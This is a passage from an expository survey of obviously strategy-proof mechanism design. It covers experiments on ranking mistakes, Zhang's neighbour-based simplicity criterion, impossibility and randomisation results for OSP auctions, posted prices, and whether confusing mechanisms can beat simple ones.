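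If presentation matters this much, a designer might keep the mechanism and describe it better. Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas study menu descriptions, which make it easier to see that a mechanism is strategy-proof. A menu description first uses only the other participants' reports to work out your menu, the set of outcomes you could get, and then gives you the one you like best according to your own report. You can see that lying can't help, because your report doesn't affect the menu, only which outcome you get from it.

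*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) explains that every strategy-proof mechanism has such a description. In a school match, for example, the designer can run the algorithm once for each school, pretending each time that you ranked that school first. Your menu is the set of schools that admit you in these runs. This description is correct but clumsy, since it repeats the algorithm many times, and it doesn't explain why the ordinary procedure, which runs once, gives the same result. The paper therefore develops a more direct menu description for deferred acceptance, and one for top trading cycles that stays close to the usual description.

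The menu description of a second-price auction is short. The other bids determine a price, and your bid only decides whether you buy at that price. Zhang reports that Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas tested this description with groups of five bidders and found no difference from the traditional description in how often people bid their values. The same kind of description did raise truthful play in median voting. So a good explanation can help where no OSP mechanism exists, but it didn't help in the auction that first made economists worry about obviousness.

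Field evidence on explanations isn't encouraging. The Israeli psychology match gave applicants a lecture for a general audience showing that honesty was best, yet about a fifth of the relevant lists contained a clear mistake. Li considers how to describe mechanisms an important topic for research and notes that few laboratory experiments have studied advice, possibly because subjects may follow it only to please the experimenter.

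### The work of writing a list

People may also submit a wrong ranking because ranking many things is hard. Hakimov and Khanna (2025), in *Complexity Beyond Incentives*, separated this difficulty from misunderstandings about strategy. They had 810 students compete for places in 27 university programs with one place each. The programs covered every combination of three universities, three fields of study and three tuition levels. Each student got a formula that turned these features into points, so the experimenters knew the correct ranking, but the student had to work it out.

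In the simplest formulas, any program at the best university was worth more than any program at the others. In the next kind, points for the three features added up, and in the most complicated kind, the value of a field also depended on the tuition. Some students ranked all 27 programs for a serial dictatorship, and others took turns choosing. A third group ranked the programs without competing for places and earned money only for accuracy.

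Students in the accuracy group had no strategic reason to misreport, but they still made many mistakes, and more when the formulas were complicated. Students who submitted the same kind of list to a serial dictatorship made significantly more mistakes than the accuracy group. Some errors in strategy-proof mechanisms are therefore slips in a difficult task, and others come from misunderstanding the incentives.

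Students who took turns did better than even the accuracy group. Hakimov and Khanna compared the formats by checking whether each student had chosen, or ranked highest, the best program still available when her turn came. The accuracy group had no incentives to misunderstand, so obviousness can't explain why turn-taking beat it. Choosing one program from those that remain is simply easier than ranking 27. This weakens turn-taking experiments as evidence for obviousness, though it matters less for Li's, where subjects only had to rank four dollar amounts.

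Shortening the form did not help students report more accurately. Many Chinese provinces make applicants rank universities first and then majors within each university. Hakimov and Khanna tried a similar form, on which students ranked universities, fields and tuition levels separately. A computer then built the full list by putting university first, field second and tuition third. Overall, students reported less accurately with this form than with the full list. They did no better with it even when university did come first in their formulas.

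Another explanation is that some of these "mistakes" are not mistakes. Li cites two papers arguing that loss aversion may explain the gap between lists and turn-taking in serial dictatorships. Someone who hates disappointment may avoid ranking an unlikely prize first so as not to raise her hopes. When people take turns, each sees what is left before choosing, so she doesn't face this risk. On this account, turn-taking works by removing a reason to rank prizes untruthfully, rather than by making the mechanism easier to understand.

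### Comparing a bid with its neighbours

All these experiments test explanations outside Li's definition. Zhang argues that the definition also overlooks part of the games' structure. To compare a bid of $4 with a bid of $7 directly in a sealed-bid auction, you have to consider several cases. But you can get from one bid to the other through a series of smaller comparisons, each of which needs only one case.

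In Zhang's auction, bids are whole dollars from $0 to $7, and a tie cancels the sale. Suppose the object is worth $3.50 to you and you are considering raising your bid by one dollar.

| Change in your bid | Matters only if the highest rival bid is | Your gain in that case |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1 | $0 | $3.50 |
| $1 to $2 | $1 | $2.50 |
| $2 to $3 | $2 | $1.50 |
| $3 to $4 | $3 | $0.50 |
| $4 to $5 | $4 | −$0.50 |
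| $5 to $6 | $5 | −$1.50 |
| $6 to $7 | $6 | −$2.50 |

In general, if your value is *v*, raising your bid from *b* to *b* + 1 changes your payoff only when the highest rival bid is exactly *b*, and then by *v* − *b*. So you only have to ask whether you would want to buy at a price of *b*. The table shows that $6 is better than $7, $5 is better than $6, and $4 is better than $5. If you start at $0, the same method takes you up to $4.

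Zhang's general definition starts with a neighbour relation, which lists the pairs of strategies that a player compares directly. One strategy improves on another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. A mechanism is local improvement solvable if a player who keeps switching to a neighbouring strategy that improves on her current one always ends up at a dominant strategy, wherever she starts. Every such mechanism is strategy-proof. Local improvement solvability is equivalent to strategy-proofness if all strategies are neighbours, and it becomes more demanding with fewer neighbours.

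The criterion also applies to ranked lists, where two lists are neighbours if they differ only in the order of two adjacent entries. In any strategy-proof matching mechanism that uses no randomness and allows any ranking, moving school B from directly below school A to directly above it either leaves your assignment unchanged or changes it from A to B. To see why, suppose that, with everyone else's reports fixed, the original list gets you *x* and the new list gets you something different, *y*. If the original list is your true ranking, reporting it must be best for you, so it ranks *x* above *y*. By the same argument, the new list ranks *y* above *x*. The lists disagree only about the order of A and B, so *x* is A and *y* is B.

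Someone with a wrong list can therefore correct it one adjacent pair at a time, by asking which of two schools she would rather have. One swap fixes the most common error in Li's serial dictatorship, which is reversing the two best prizes. But the method can break down if she knows that a swap has no effect. Suppose you choose second from four objects, you truly rank them A, B, C, D, and you have written A, C, D, B. You always get one of the first two objects on your list, so swapping D and B changes nothing, and the other two swaps can only make you worse off. No single swap helps, and you get C instead of B whenever the first person takes A.

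This approach offers an explanation of the passive clock. When a live clock shows $2, the choice between quitting and staying one more step is a choice between bids of $2 and $3, which is one row of the table. The live clock has the bidder consider the rows one at a time. The passive clock displays them as it works through the bids, while the ordinary sealed-bid auction doesn't draw attention to any of them. Zhang predicts that when two mechanisms have the same outcomes and the same path to the dominant strategy, people will do better in the one that makes the small comparisons more noticeable.

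The closest earlier idea is the local dominance of Catonini and Xue, which also relies on small comparisons. An early version of their paper built a dynamic game for top trading cycles, which generally has no OSP mechanism. But local dominance coincides with obvious dominance where everybody moves once, so truthful bidding is not locally dominant in either the passive clock or the plain sealed-bid auction. Local dominance therefore can't explain why people do better with one than with the other.

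### An easy game that fails and a hard one that passes

Zhang also uses examples to argue that Li's criterion misclassifies some games. In one, two players each pick a number from 0 to 3 and receive their own number plus four times the other's. Picking a number one higher always earns a player exactly one more, but Zhang proves that no order of moves can make the game OSP.

Suppose you receive your own number plus the other player's, without the multiple of four. The designer can now let the two of you take turns raising your numbers by one, with the rule that anyone who stops can't start again. Say both numbers are at 1 and it is your turn.

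- Without the multiple, stopping earns you at most 1 + 3 = 4, and continuing to 3 earns you at least 3 + 1 = 4. Continuing is obviously dominant.
- With the multiple, stopping may earn you 1 + 4 × 3 = 13, and continuing to 3 may earn you only 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. The inequality fails.

In both versions, you should always pick the highest number. But only one has an OSP mechanism, because of a multiple that doesn't affect what you should do.

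Sudoku shows the opposite problem. Suppose you earn one point for filling in the grid correctly and nothing otherwise. There are no opponents and no randomness, so each way of filling in the grid has one possible result, and the correct solution is obviously dominant. The game even passes the test for players who can't plan any future moves. If you fill in one square at a time, the worst that can follow a correct digit is 0, because you may make a mistake later, but the best that can follow a wrong digit is also 0.

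Sudoku fails Zhang's criterion. If two squares are wrong, correcting one of them still earns you nothing, so comparing an answer with its neighbours won't lead you to the solution. Chess positions from which White can force a win fail for a similar reason, though they are OSP for White. Sudoku is hard because you have to search for the right answer, and Li's criterion leaves out that difficulty. In 2023, Moshe Babaioff, Shahar Dobzinski and Ron Kupfer proposed measuring it by primitive complexity, the number of operations someone needs to find the best item on a menu. By that measure, choosing between two rooms is easy and choosing among all the ways to fill in a Sudoku grid is hard, though both satisfy Li's criterion.

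Zhang's criterion doesn't really measure the difficulty of searching either. Suppose the puzzle paid one point for each correct square. Correcting any wrong square would then be an improvement, so the game would be local improvement solvable. But you would still have to work out the correct digits, so the puzzle would be as hard as before. Zhang acknowledges that the criterion measures whether small steps lead to the best strategy, not how hard it is to judge each step.

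The examples also rest on intuition about which games are easy. Sudoku is clearly harder than picking the highest number, but Li warns that training in economics distorts such judgements. This is one reason he gives for having formal criteria that experiments can test.

### Limits of the neighbour account

Whether a mechanism passes the test depends on which strategies count as neighbours. The clock auction passes if neighbours are quitting prices one step apart, which seems the natural comparison. It can fail if neighbours are complete plans that differ at a single price. Suppose the object is worth $3.50 to you, and you plan to quit at $2 but to stay until $7 if you somehow find yourself still in after that. If you changed only what you do at $2, you would stay in until $7 and might lose money. Changing only what you do later has no effect, because you quit at $2. So no single change improves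 the plan, although it isn't dominant. Zhang treats the neighbour relation as part of how the designer presents the mechanism, and has no theory of which comparisons people make.

The sealed-bid second-price auction also passes the test, although people have bid incorrectly in laboratory experiments with it since the 1980s. Zhang argues that a path to the best bid exists but people don't notice it. This explanation depends mostly on how noticeable the comparisons are, which Zhang doesn't formalize. It also doesn't explain why people overbid rather than underbid, since the table leads a bidder to $4 equally well from above or below.

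Learning from feedback explains the effect of the passive clock at least as well as comparing neighbouring bids does. Subjects saw the clock only after bidding, so they could have improved from the second round onwards by watching what happened to their bids. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that bidding with the passive clock lagged about one round behind bidding with the live one when rivals' exits were hidden, which fits both explanations. Neither obviousness nor comparing neighbouring bids explains the benefit of seeing rivals leave, which Zhang attributes to learning.

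Some other evidence fits poorly with Zhang's account. In the experiment on dividing 20 units, participants in the step-by-step procedure had to make exactly these small comparisons, and the outcomes were no better than with simultaneous reports. In 2000, Ronald Harstad reported an experiment in which bidders marked each price on a list as acceptable or not, and the highest acceptable price became their sealed bid. Marking each price is much like answering a row of the table. Yet people underbid, their bids varied widely, and practice with the list helped them less in later second-price auctions than practice with a clock did. Harstad attributes most of what bidders learn on the clock to discovering that overbidding loses money, which is again feedback.

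Zhang plans an experiment that would hold obviousness fixed. It would compare Ausubel's auction, which asks bidders how many units they want at each price, with a variant that asks about each unit separately. In the variant, a bidder who still wants three units would first be asked whether she wants to keep the third, and would decide about the second only if she gives up the third. Neither version is OSP for someone who wants several units, and both show her the same rising price and hide her rivals' decisions. If people bid more truthfully when they consider one unit at a time, neither obviousness nor seeing a clock could explain the difference.

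## What does a designer give up by insisting on it?

A designer who insists on an obviously strategy-proof (OSP) mechanism mainly gives up better outcomes, because some of the best choice rules have no OSP mechanism and the designer has to settle for a worse rule. Computer scientists have measured how much worse, mostly for auctions of several objects. Insisting on OSP adds little computing time, since Golowich and Li found that searching for an OSP mechanism is about as hard as searching for a strategy-proof one.

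They usually judge these auctions by welfare, which is the sum of the bidders' values for what they get. Payments cancel out because the seller receives what the bidders pay. An auction has an approximation ratio of *α* if its welfare is at least 1/*α* of the maximum for every combination of types. A ratio of 1 means the auction is always efficient, and a ratio of 2 means it may lose up to half of the possible welfare.

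### Selling everything as one lot

An auctioneer can always sell all the objects as one lot in an ascending clock auction, which is OSP. With *m* objects and *n* bidders, the approximation ratio is *k*, the smaller of *m* and *n*. The best allocation has at most *k* winners, so at least one of them contributes at least 1/*k* of its welfare, and the bidder who wins the lot values it at least that much. The loss is this large if, for example, ten bidders each want a different one of ten paintings and value it at $100. The lot then goes to one of them and produces $100 of welfare instead of $1,000.

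When each bidder's value for a set of objects is the sum of her values for the separate objects, a strategy-proof auction can guarantee an efficient result. The auctioneer sells each object in its own sealed second-price auction. Bade and Gonczarowski proved that no OSP auction can guarantee efficiency in this setting if there are two or more objects and losers pay nothing.

Suppose Ann and Bea each value a bottle of wine and a violin at whole-dollar amounts from $0 to $10, and Ann values each object at $5. If Ann is honest, she may get nothing, because Bea may value both at $10. If Ann pretends to be any other type that wants at least one of the objects, she may gain $4 or more, because Bea may value that object at nothing and the other at $1. The auctioneer therefore can't ask a question that separates Ann from any of those types. The auctioneer can at most ask Ann whether both objects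 are worthless to her.

Suppose Ann and Bea both say no to that question. With a single object, the auctioneer could move on to ask about a value of $1, as in a rising clock. But Bea's answer doesn't show which object she wants. She may still value the wine at nothing and the violin at $1, or the reverse, so Ann's comparison has the same result as before and the auctioneer can't move on.

### Can any OSP auction beat the single lot?

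*Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Ron, 2023) proves that no auction without random draws can, if honest bidders never lose money and the auctioneer never pays bidders. The second condition excludes personal-clock auctions that pay bidders for being out.

To beat the single lot with two bidders and two objects, an auction must always achieve more than half of the maximum welfare. Suppose some OSP auction does this, and consider four types that Ann might have.

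| Ann's type | Value of the wine | Value of the violin |
|---|---|---|
| Small wine | $1 | $0 |
| Big wine | $48 | $0 |
| Big violin | $0 | $48 |
| Both | $10 | $8 |

Bea has the same four types with the wine and the violin swapped. Either Ann or Bea must be the first to make a choice that depends on her type. If it is Ann, Bea could still be any of her four types at that point.

1. Suppose Ann is "big wine". If she is honest, Bea may also value the wine at $48, and Ann then gains at most $24. The auction would have to give Bea the wine if Ann valued it at $24, so at any price below $24, an Ann with that value would have a reason to exaggerate.
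2. If the same Ann pretends to be "small wine", Bea may want only the violin, at $1. Each must then get her object, because one object alone would produce only half of the maximum. Ann pays at most $1 and gains at least $47. If she pretends to be "both" against the same Bea, she gets the wine, pays at most $18 and gains at least $30. The auctioneer therefore can't separate "big wine" from either of these types.
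3. Now suppose Ann is "both" and Bea wants only the wine, at $48. Bea must get the wine, but the auction may or may not give Ann the violin.
   - If it does, Ann pays at most $8. A "big violin" Ann could then gain at least $40 by pretending to be "both", while honesty might bring her no more than $24.
   - If it doesn't, "both" gets nothing. She might have gained at least $6 by pretending to be "big violin", since the violin would cost her at most $2 if Bea valued it at only $1.

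Either way, the auctioneer can't tell any of the four types apart, and the same is true for Bea. The auction would have to end the same way for all 16 combinations of types, so it can't always achieve more than half of the maximum.

Ron extends the argument to any number of bidders and objects, so no deterministic OSP auction can achieve a better ratio than selling everything as a single lot. The result also holds when each bidder wants only one object, and when each wants one particular bundle that the auctioneer doesn't know.

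The bound depends on bidders having many possible values. Suppose each object is worth $0, $5 or $8 to each bidder. The auctioneer can price every object at $5 and let the bidders take turns buying, first the objects worth $8 to them and then, in a second round, any leftovers worth $5 to them. Bidders gain $3 on each object from the first round and nothing on those from the second, so they have no reason to hold back or take more. This mechanism is OSP and efficient.

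The comparison is also less one-sided when preferences are complicated. A bidder who may value every subset of 30 objects differently has over a billion values to report. For such bidders, according to *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (2026), the best known deterministic strategy-proof mechanisms with manageable communication have a ratio of order *m*/log *m*. Bundling everything into one lot is not much worse.

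### Tossing coins first

Ron and Schoepflin (2025), in *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, let the auctioneer choose at random among several OSP auctions before the bidding starts. Bidders don't need to consider the odds, because the mechanism they face is OSP whichever auction is drawn. The approximation ratio now compares the average welfare over the draws with the maximum welfare, still for the worst combination of types.

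With Ann and Bea, the auctioneer can pick one bidder and one object at random, give that bidder the object for free, and sell the other object in an ascending clock auction. Each object has a 50% chance of being auctioned, in which case the bidder who values it more wins it, and a 50% chance of being given away, in which case that bidder gets it half the time. Each object therefore goes to the bidder who values it more at least 75% of the time, so average welfare is at least 75% of the maximum. If Ann wants only the wine and Bea only the violin, and each values hers at $48, the single lot produces $48 of welfare out of a possible $96, while the random mechanism produces $72 on average.

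With more bidders, the auctioneer can use some of them to set prices for the others. She tosses a coin for each bidder to decide whether they join the sample or the buyers. She asks the sampled bidders for their values, then offers each object to the buyers at the highest value anyone in the sample reported for it. When a bidder's values for separate objects add up, an object always goes to the person who values it most if that person is a buyer and the runner-up is in the sample. This happens a quarter of the time, so the ratio is at most 4, however many bidders and objects there are. When bidders want only one object each, a similar method has a ratio of about 2.72.

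Sampling gets around the problem that the auctioneer knows nothing about the other bidders when the first one speaks, but it is an unattractive way to run an auction. About half of the bidders can't win anything, so they have no reason to lie about their values or to report them carefully. Ron and Schoepflin also acknowledge that people may find it hard to verify a random draw. A seller who draws the sample in private could put whoever she likes in it.

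Randomisation recovers only some of the lost welfare. Ron and Schoepflin prove that no randomised OSP mechanism can guarantee more than 87.5% of the maximum welfare, whether bidders' values for the objects add up or each bidder wants only one object. The exact limit is unknown even for two bidders and two objects, where it lies between 75% and 87.5%.

### Prices for buyers the seller knows something about

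These bounds apply to a seller who knows nothing about her bidders and wants a guarantee for every combination of types. A seller who knows the distributions of her buyers' values may care more about average welfare. She can then post prices and let buyers come one at a time.

Suppose she has one painting and posts a price *p*. Let *M* be the expected value of the highest valuation among her buyers, and let *q* be the probability that the painting sells. The welfare from a sale is the price plus the buyer's gain. The price contributes *q* × *p* on average. Every buyer has at least a 1 − *q* chance of finding the painting unsold, and if values are independent, this chance doesn't depend on her own value. The buyers' gains therefore add up to at least (1 − *q*) × (*M* − *p*), and

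expected welfare ≥ *q* × *p* + (1 − *q*) × (*M* − *p*).

If the seller sets *p* = *M*/2, the right-hand side is *M*/2 whatever *q* is, so she is sure of at least half of the best expected welfare.

Michal Feldman, Nick Gravin and Brendan Lucier extended this guarantee to several objects in 2015. The seller prices each object at half of its expected contribution to the maximum welfare (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026, *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*). The guarantee covers buyers with additive values, buyers who want only one object and many cases in between. Each buyer picks her favourite set from what is left. This choice settles her outcome, so the mechanism is OSP and requires no planning ahead.

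The guarantee holds on average over the buyers' values, so it doesn't contradict Ron's theorem. For particular buyers, posted prices can do much worse than a single lot. If everyone values the painting at less than *M*/2, it doesn't sell and welfare is zero, so posted prices have no finite approximation ratio in Ron's sense. The seller also needs to know the distributions to set her prices, and Ron's theorem doesn't assume that she does.

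The lost half comes from serving buyers one at a time, not from requiring obvious strategy-proofness. Suppose the first buyer values the painting at $100, and the second values it at $10,000 with a probability of 1% and otherwise at nothing. Giving the painting to whoever values it more yields an expected welfare of $199. But the seller has to decide about the first buyer before she meets the second, so expected welfare is only $100 whether she sells or waits. If both buyers were present, an ascending auction, which is also obviously strategy-proof, would achieve the full $199.

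A seller who doesn't know the distributions can learn good prices from past data. Setting *p* = *M*/2 is risky because the average may depend mostly on rare, very high values that don't appear in the data. But the inequality also gives *M*/2 if she chooses the price at which the painting sells exactly half the time, which is much easier to estimate. Rubinstein and Singla use a relaxed version of this idea to get arbitrarily close to the guarantee of one half for many objects. The number of samples they need per buyer grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of objects.

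### Machines and large markets

What a designer gives up by insisting on obvious strategy-proofness also depends on her goal. Suppose Ann and Bea each own a machine, and a designer wants two identical jobs finished as soon as possible. Each owner privately knows whether her machine takes 1, 3 or 9 hours per job, and each hour it runs costs her a dollar. If the machines are equally fast, the best schedule gives each of them one job. Otherwise, it gives both jobs to the faster machine, which can finish two jobs before the slower one finishes one.

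The best schedule never gives a faster machine fewer jobs, so the designer can make it strategy-proof with suitable payments. But a question can separate two speeds only if the faster machine is sure to get at least as many jobs as the slower one could get, whatever the other owner's speed. So no question can separate a 1-hour machine, which may get only one job, from a 3-hour machine, which may get two, or a 3-hour machine, which may get none, from a 9-hour machine, which may get one. This rules out every question the designer could ask, so the best schedule has no OSP mechanism. If she instead auctions both jobs as one lot to the owner who will do them for the least money, the work never takes more than twice as long as necessary.

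Diodato Ferraioli, Carmine Ventre and several co-authors studied such scheduling problems in general and found that obvious strategy-proofness can lead to worse schedules. The designer can still achieve the best schedule by monitoring the machines, so that an owner who claims to be slow has to bear the costs of being slow. Ferraioli, Paolo Penna and Ventre also studied sales of identical units to bidders who each want a fixed, publicly known number of them. Ron reports that the approximation ratio of any deterministic OSP mechanism for these sales must grow at least as fast as the square root of log *n*, and that known deterministic mechanisms achieve a ratio of the order of log *n*. If the quantities are private, the best deterministic ratio rises again to the smaller of *m* and *n*. With random draws, Ron and Schoepflin get a ratio of at most 400 for any number of bidders and units, whether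 or not the quantities are private.

In some large markets, the designer gives up almost no profit. Simon Loertscher and Leslie Marx (2020) studied a platform that trades for profit with buyers and sellers who each want to trade one unit. It raises a clock price for the buyers and lowers one for the sellers, and it must decide when to stop without knowing the distributions of their values. It estimates what it needs from the prices at which people have quit. Suppose 40 buyers remain at a price of $60, and the most recent ones quit about a dollar apart. Serving one more buyer would add about $60 of revenue but mean charging the other 40 about a dollar less each, so revenue would rise by about $20. The platform can compare this with what another unit would cost it on the sellers' side. As the market grows, these estimates improve, and the platform's profit approaches what the best mechanism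 would earn if the platform knew the distributions.

### Letting people choose their work

A designer who cannot offer money may wonder whether to give people a choice. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2026) considers a hospital that assigns cases to doctors. The hospital knows how well each doctor handles each kind of case, but not which cases each doctor finds burdensome. Every doctor has the right to keep her current workload.

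Suppose Dr Ann is better with hearts and Dr Bea is better with lungs, but both now treat heart and lung cases. The hospital can ask Ann whether she would give up four lung cases for four of Bea's heart cases, ask Bea about the reverse, and make the swap if both agree. If Ann prefers the swap, saying yes either gets her the swap or leaves her with her present workload, and saying no always leaves her with her present workload, so it is obvious that she should say yes.

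Valenzuela-Stookey studies mechanisms in which each person picks a set of possible workloads from a menu, and the designer then chooses a workload from that set. The main theorem is that if any mechanism can use people's equilibrium choices to improve on the status quo, an OSP mechanism of this kind can too. It assumes that everyone has the same range of possible preferences and currently does some of every task. Under these assumptions, letting people choose helps whenever preferences are uncertain and people differ in how well they perform the tasks.

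Each option on the OSP menus is a direction of exchange from the present workload, such as "more hearts, fewer lungs", and the designer decides how much is exchanged. No two options may reduce the same kind of task, which ensures that a doctor never strictly prefers two different exchanges to her present workload. If Ann could exchange lung cases for either heart cases or kidney cases, she might like both options. Neither choice would then be obvious, because she might get no exchange from the one she picked when the other could have brought her a large one.

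The theorem shows that an OSP mechanism can capture some of the gain from choice, but it doesn't show how much. Finding the best OSP menus is a hard computational problem, which Valenzuela-Stookey doesn't solve.

### Should the mechanism be simple at all?

All these comparisons assume that a designer who faces unsophisticated people should give each of them an obvious choice. Jiangtao Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, question this. They assume only that players avoid obviously dominated strategies. A strategy is obviously dominated if, from the point where it first differs from some other strategy, its best outcome is no better than the other's worst. In an OSP mechanism, this assumption is enough to predict what everyone does. In other mechanisms, some players are confused and the designer can't predict their choices, but she may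 not need to if she likes every result those choices could produce.

Their main example is a platform on which Ann and Bea can each buy or sell one unit of an asset. Ann values it at $0 or $20, and Bea at $10 or $30. The probability is 40% that both have their lower value, 40% that both have their higher value, and 10% for each of the other two combinations. The platform charges the buyer a fee of $10 on top of the price. The most profitable OSP mechanism has two steps:

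1. The platform asks Ann whether she will sell at $0. If she agrees, Bea buys.
2. If Ann refuses, the platform asks Bea whether she will sell at $10. If she agrees, Ann buys. If she refuses, nobody trades.

Trade fails only when both have their higher value, so the expected profit is $6. Now suppose the platform adds a third step:

3. If Bea refuses, the platform asks Ann whether she will sell at $20. If she agrees, Bea buys.

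This step confuses Ann if she values the asset at $0. If she agrees to sell at the start, she is certain to get nothing. If she refuses, she may later sell for $20, or she may have to pay $20 for an asset that is worthless to her. Neither choice is obviously dominated. Whichever she makes, somebody trades, so the platform now always earns $10. Li and Dworczak say that a confusing mechanism strongly dominates the best simple one if, as here, the designer expects to do better however the players resolve their confusion.

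The extra profit has a cost for Ann. When her value is $0, Bea's is $10 with a probability of 80%, so Ann loses $12 on average if she refuses at the start. She is willing to join because she can see that selling at the start is no worse than staying away. Li and Dworczak prove that no confusing mechanism strongly dominates the best simple one if the platform must ensure that no choice a confused trader might make leaves her worse off than staying away.

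A confusing mechanism can also serve the players' interests. Suppose Ann and Bea are choosing between a park, a library and a car park, and the designer cares most about whoever likes the result less. The best OSP mechanism makes one of them a dictator. The designer could instead let Ann pick the park, pick the library, or let Bea choose between the park and the car park. Ann is confused only if she ranks the car park first and the park last, because letting Bea choose could then get her either her first choice or her last. If all rankings are equally likely, the designer does better than under a dictatorship whatever Ann does when she is confused, because Bea now has some influence.

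Making the choice obvious for one type may force the designer to change the outcomes for everyone else. The designer may then do better by letting that type be confused, especially if it is rare or the designer cares little about what happens to it. This argument doesn't apply if the designer can always accommodate another type without changing the other types' outcomes.

Strong dominance is also impossible in a standard single-object auction where the seller wants revenue. The only temptation that limits her revenue is a bidder's temptation to imitate someone with a slightly lower value. Li and Dworczak show that no confusing mechanism can guarantee more revenue than the seller could get if this were the only kind of temptation she faced. An ascending clock auction with the right reserve price already achieves that revenue.

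Even there, they argue, a seller might gain something at no risk by letting bidders jump ahead of the clock. Suppose you value a painting at $100, the price is $40, and you can bid $70 immediately. Jumping is a mistake if your rivals would have quit at $45. But it isn't obviously dominated, because it might win you the painting and a gain of $30, while waiting might win you nothing. If nobody jumps, the seller earns the same as before, and if somebody does, she expects to earn more. With a single buyer, however, if the best posted price is unique, no mechanism that protects buyers from losses can match its revenue in every case and beat it in some.

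The assumption about behaviour is so weak that it leads to some odd conclusions. For example, a seller could take a coin that almost always lands tails and offer a bidder a bet that pays a million dollars on heads and costs a million on tails. Accepting is not obviously dominated, since the coin might land heads, so in the best case for the seller her expected revenue has no limit. Hardly anyone would accept this bet. Li and Dworczak present the bet as an illustration of the theory, and suggest testing in the laboratory whether people make jump bids.
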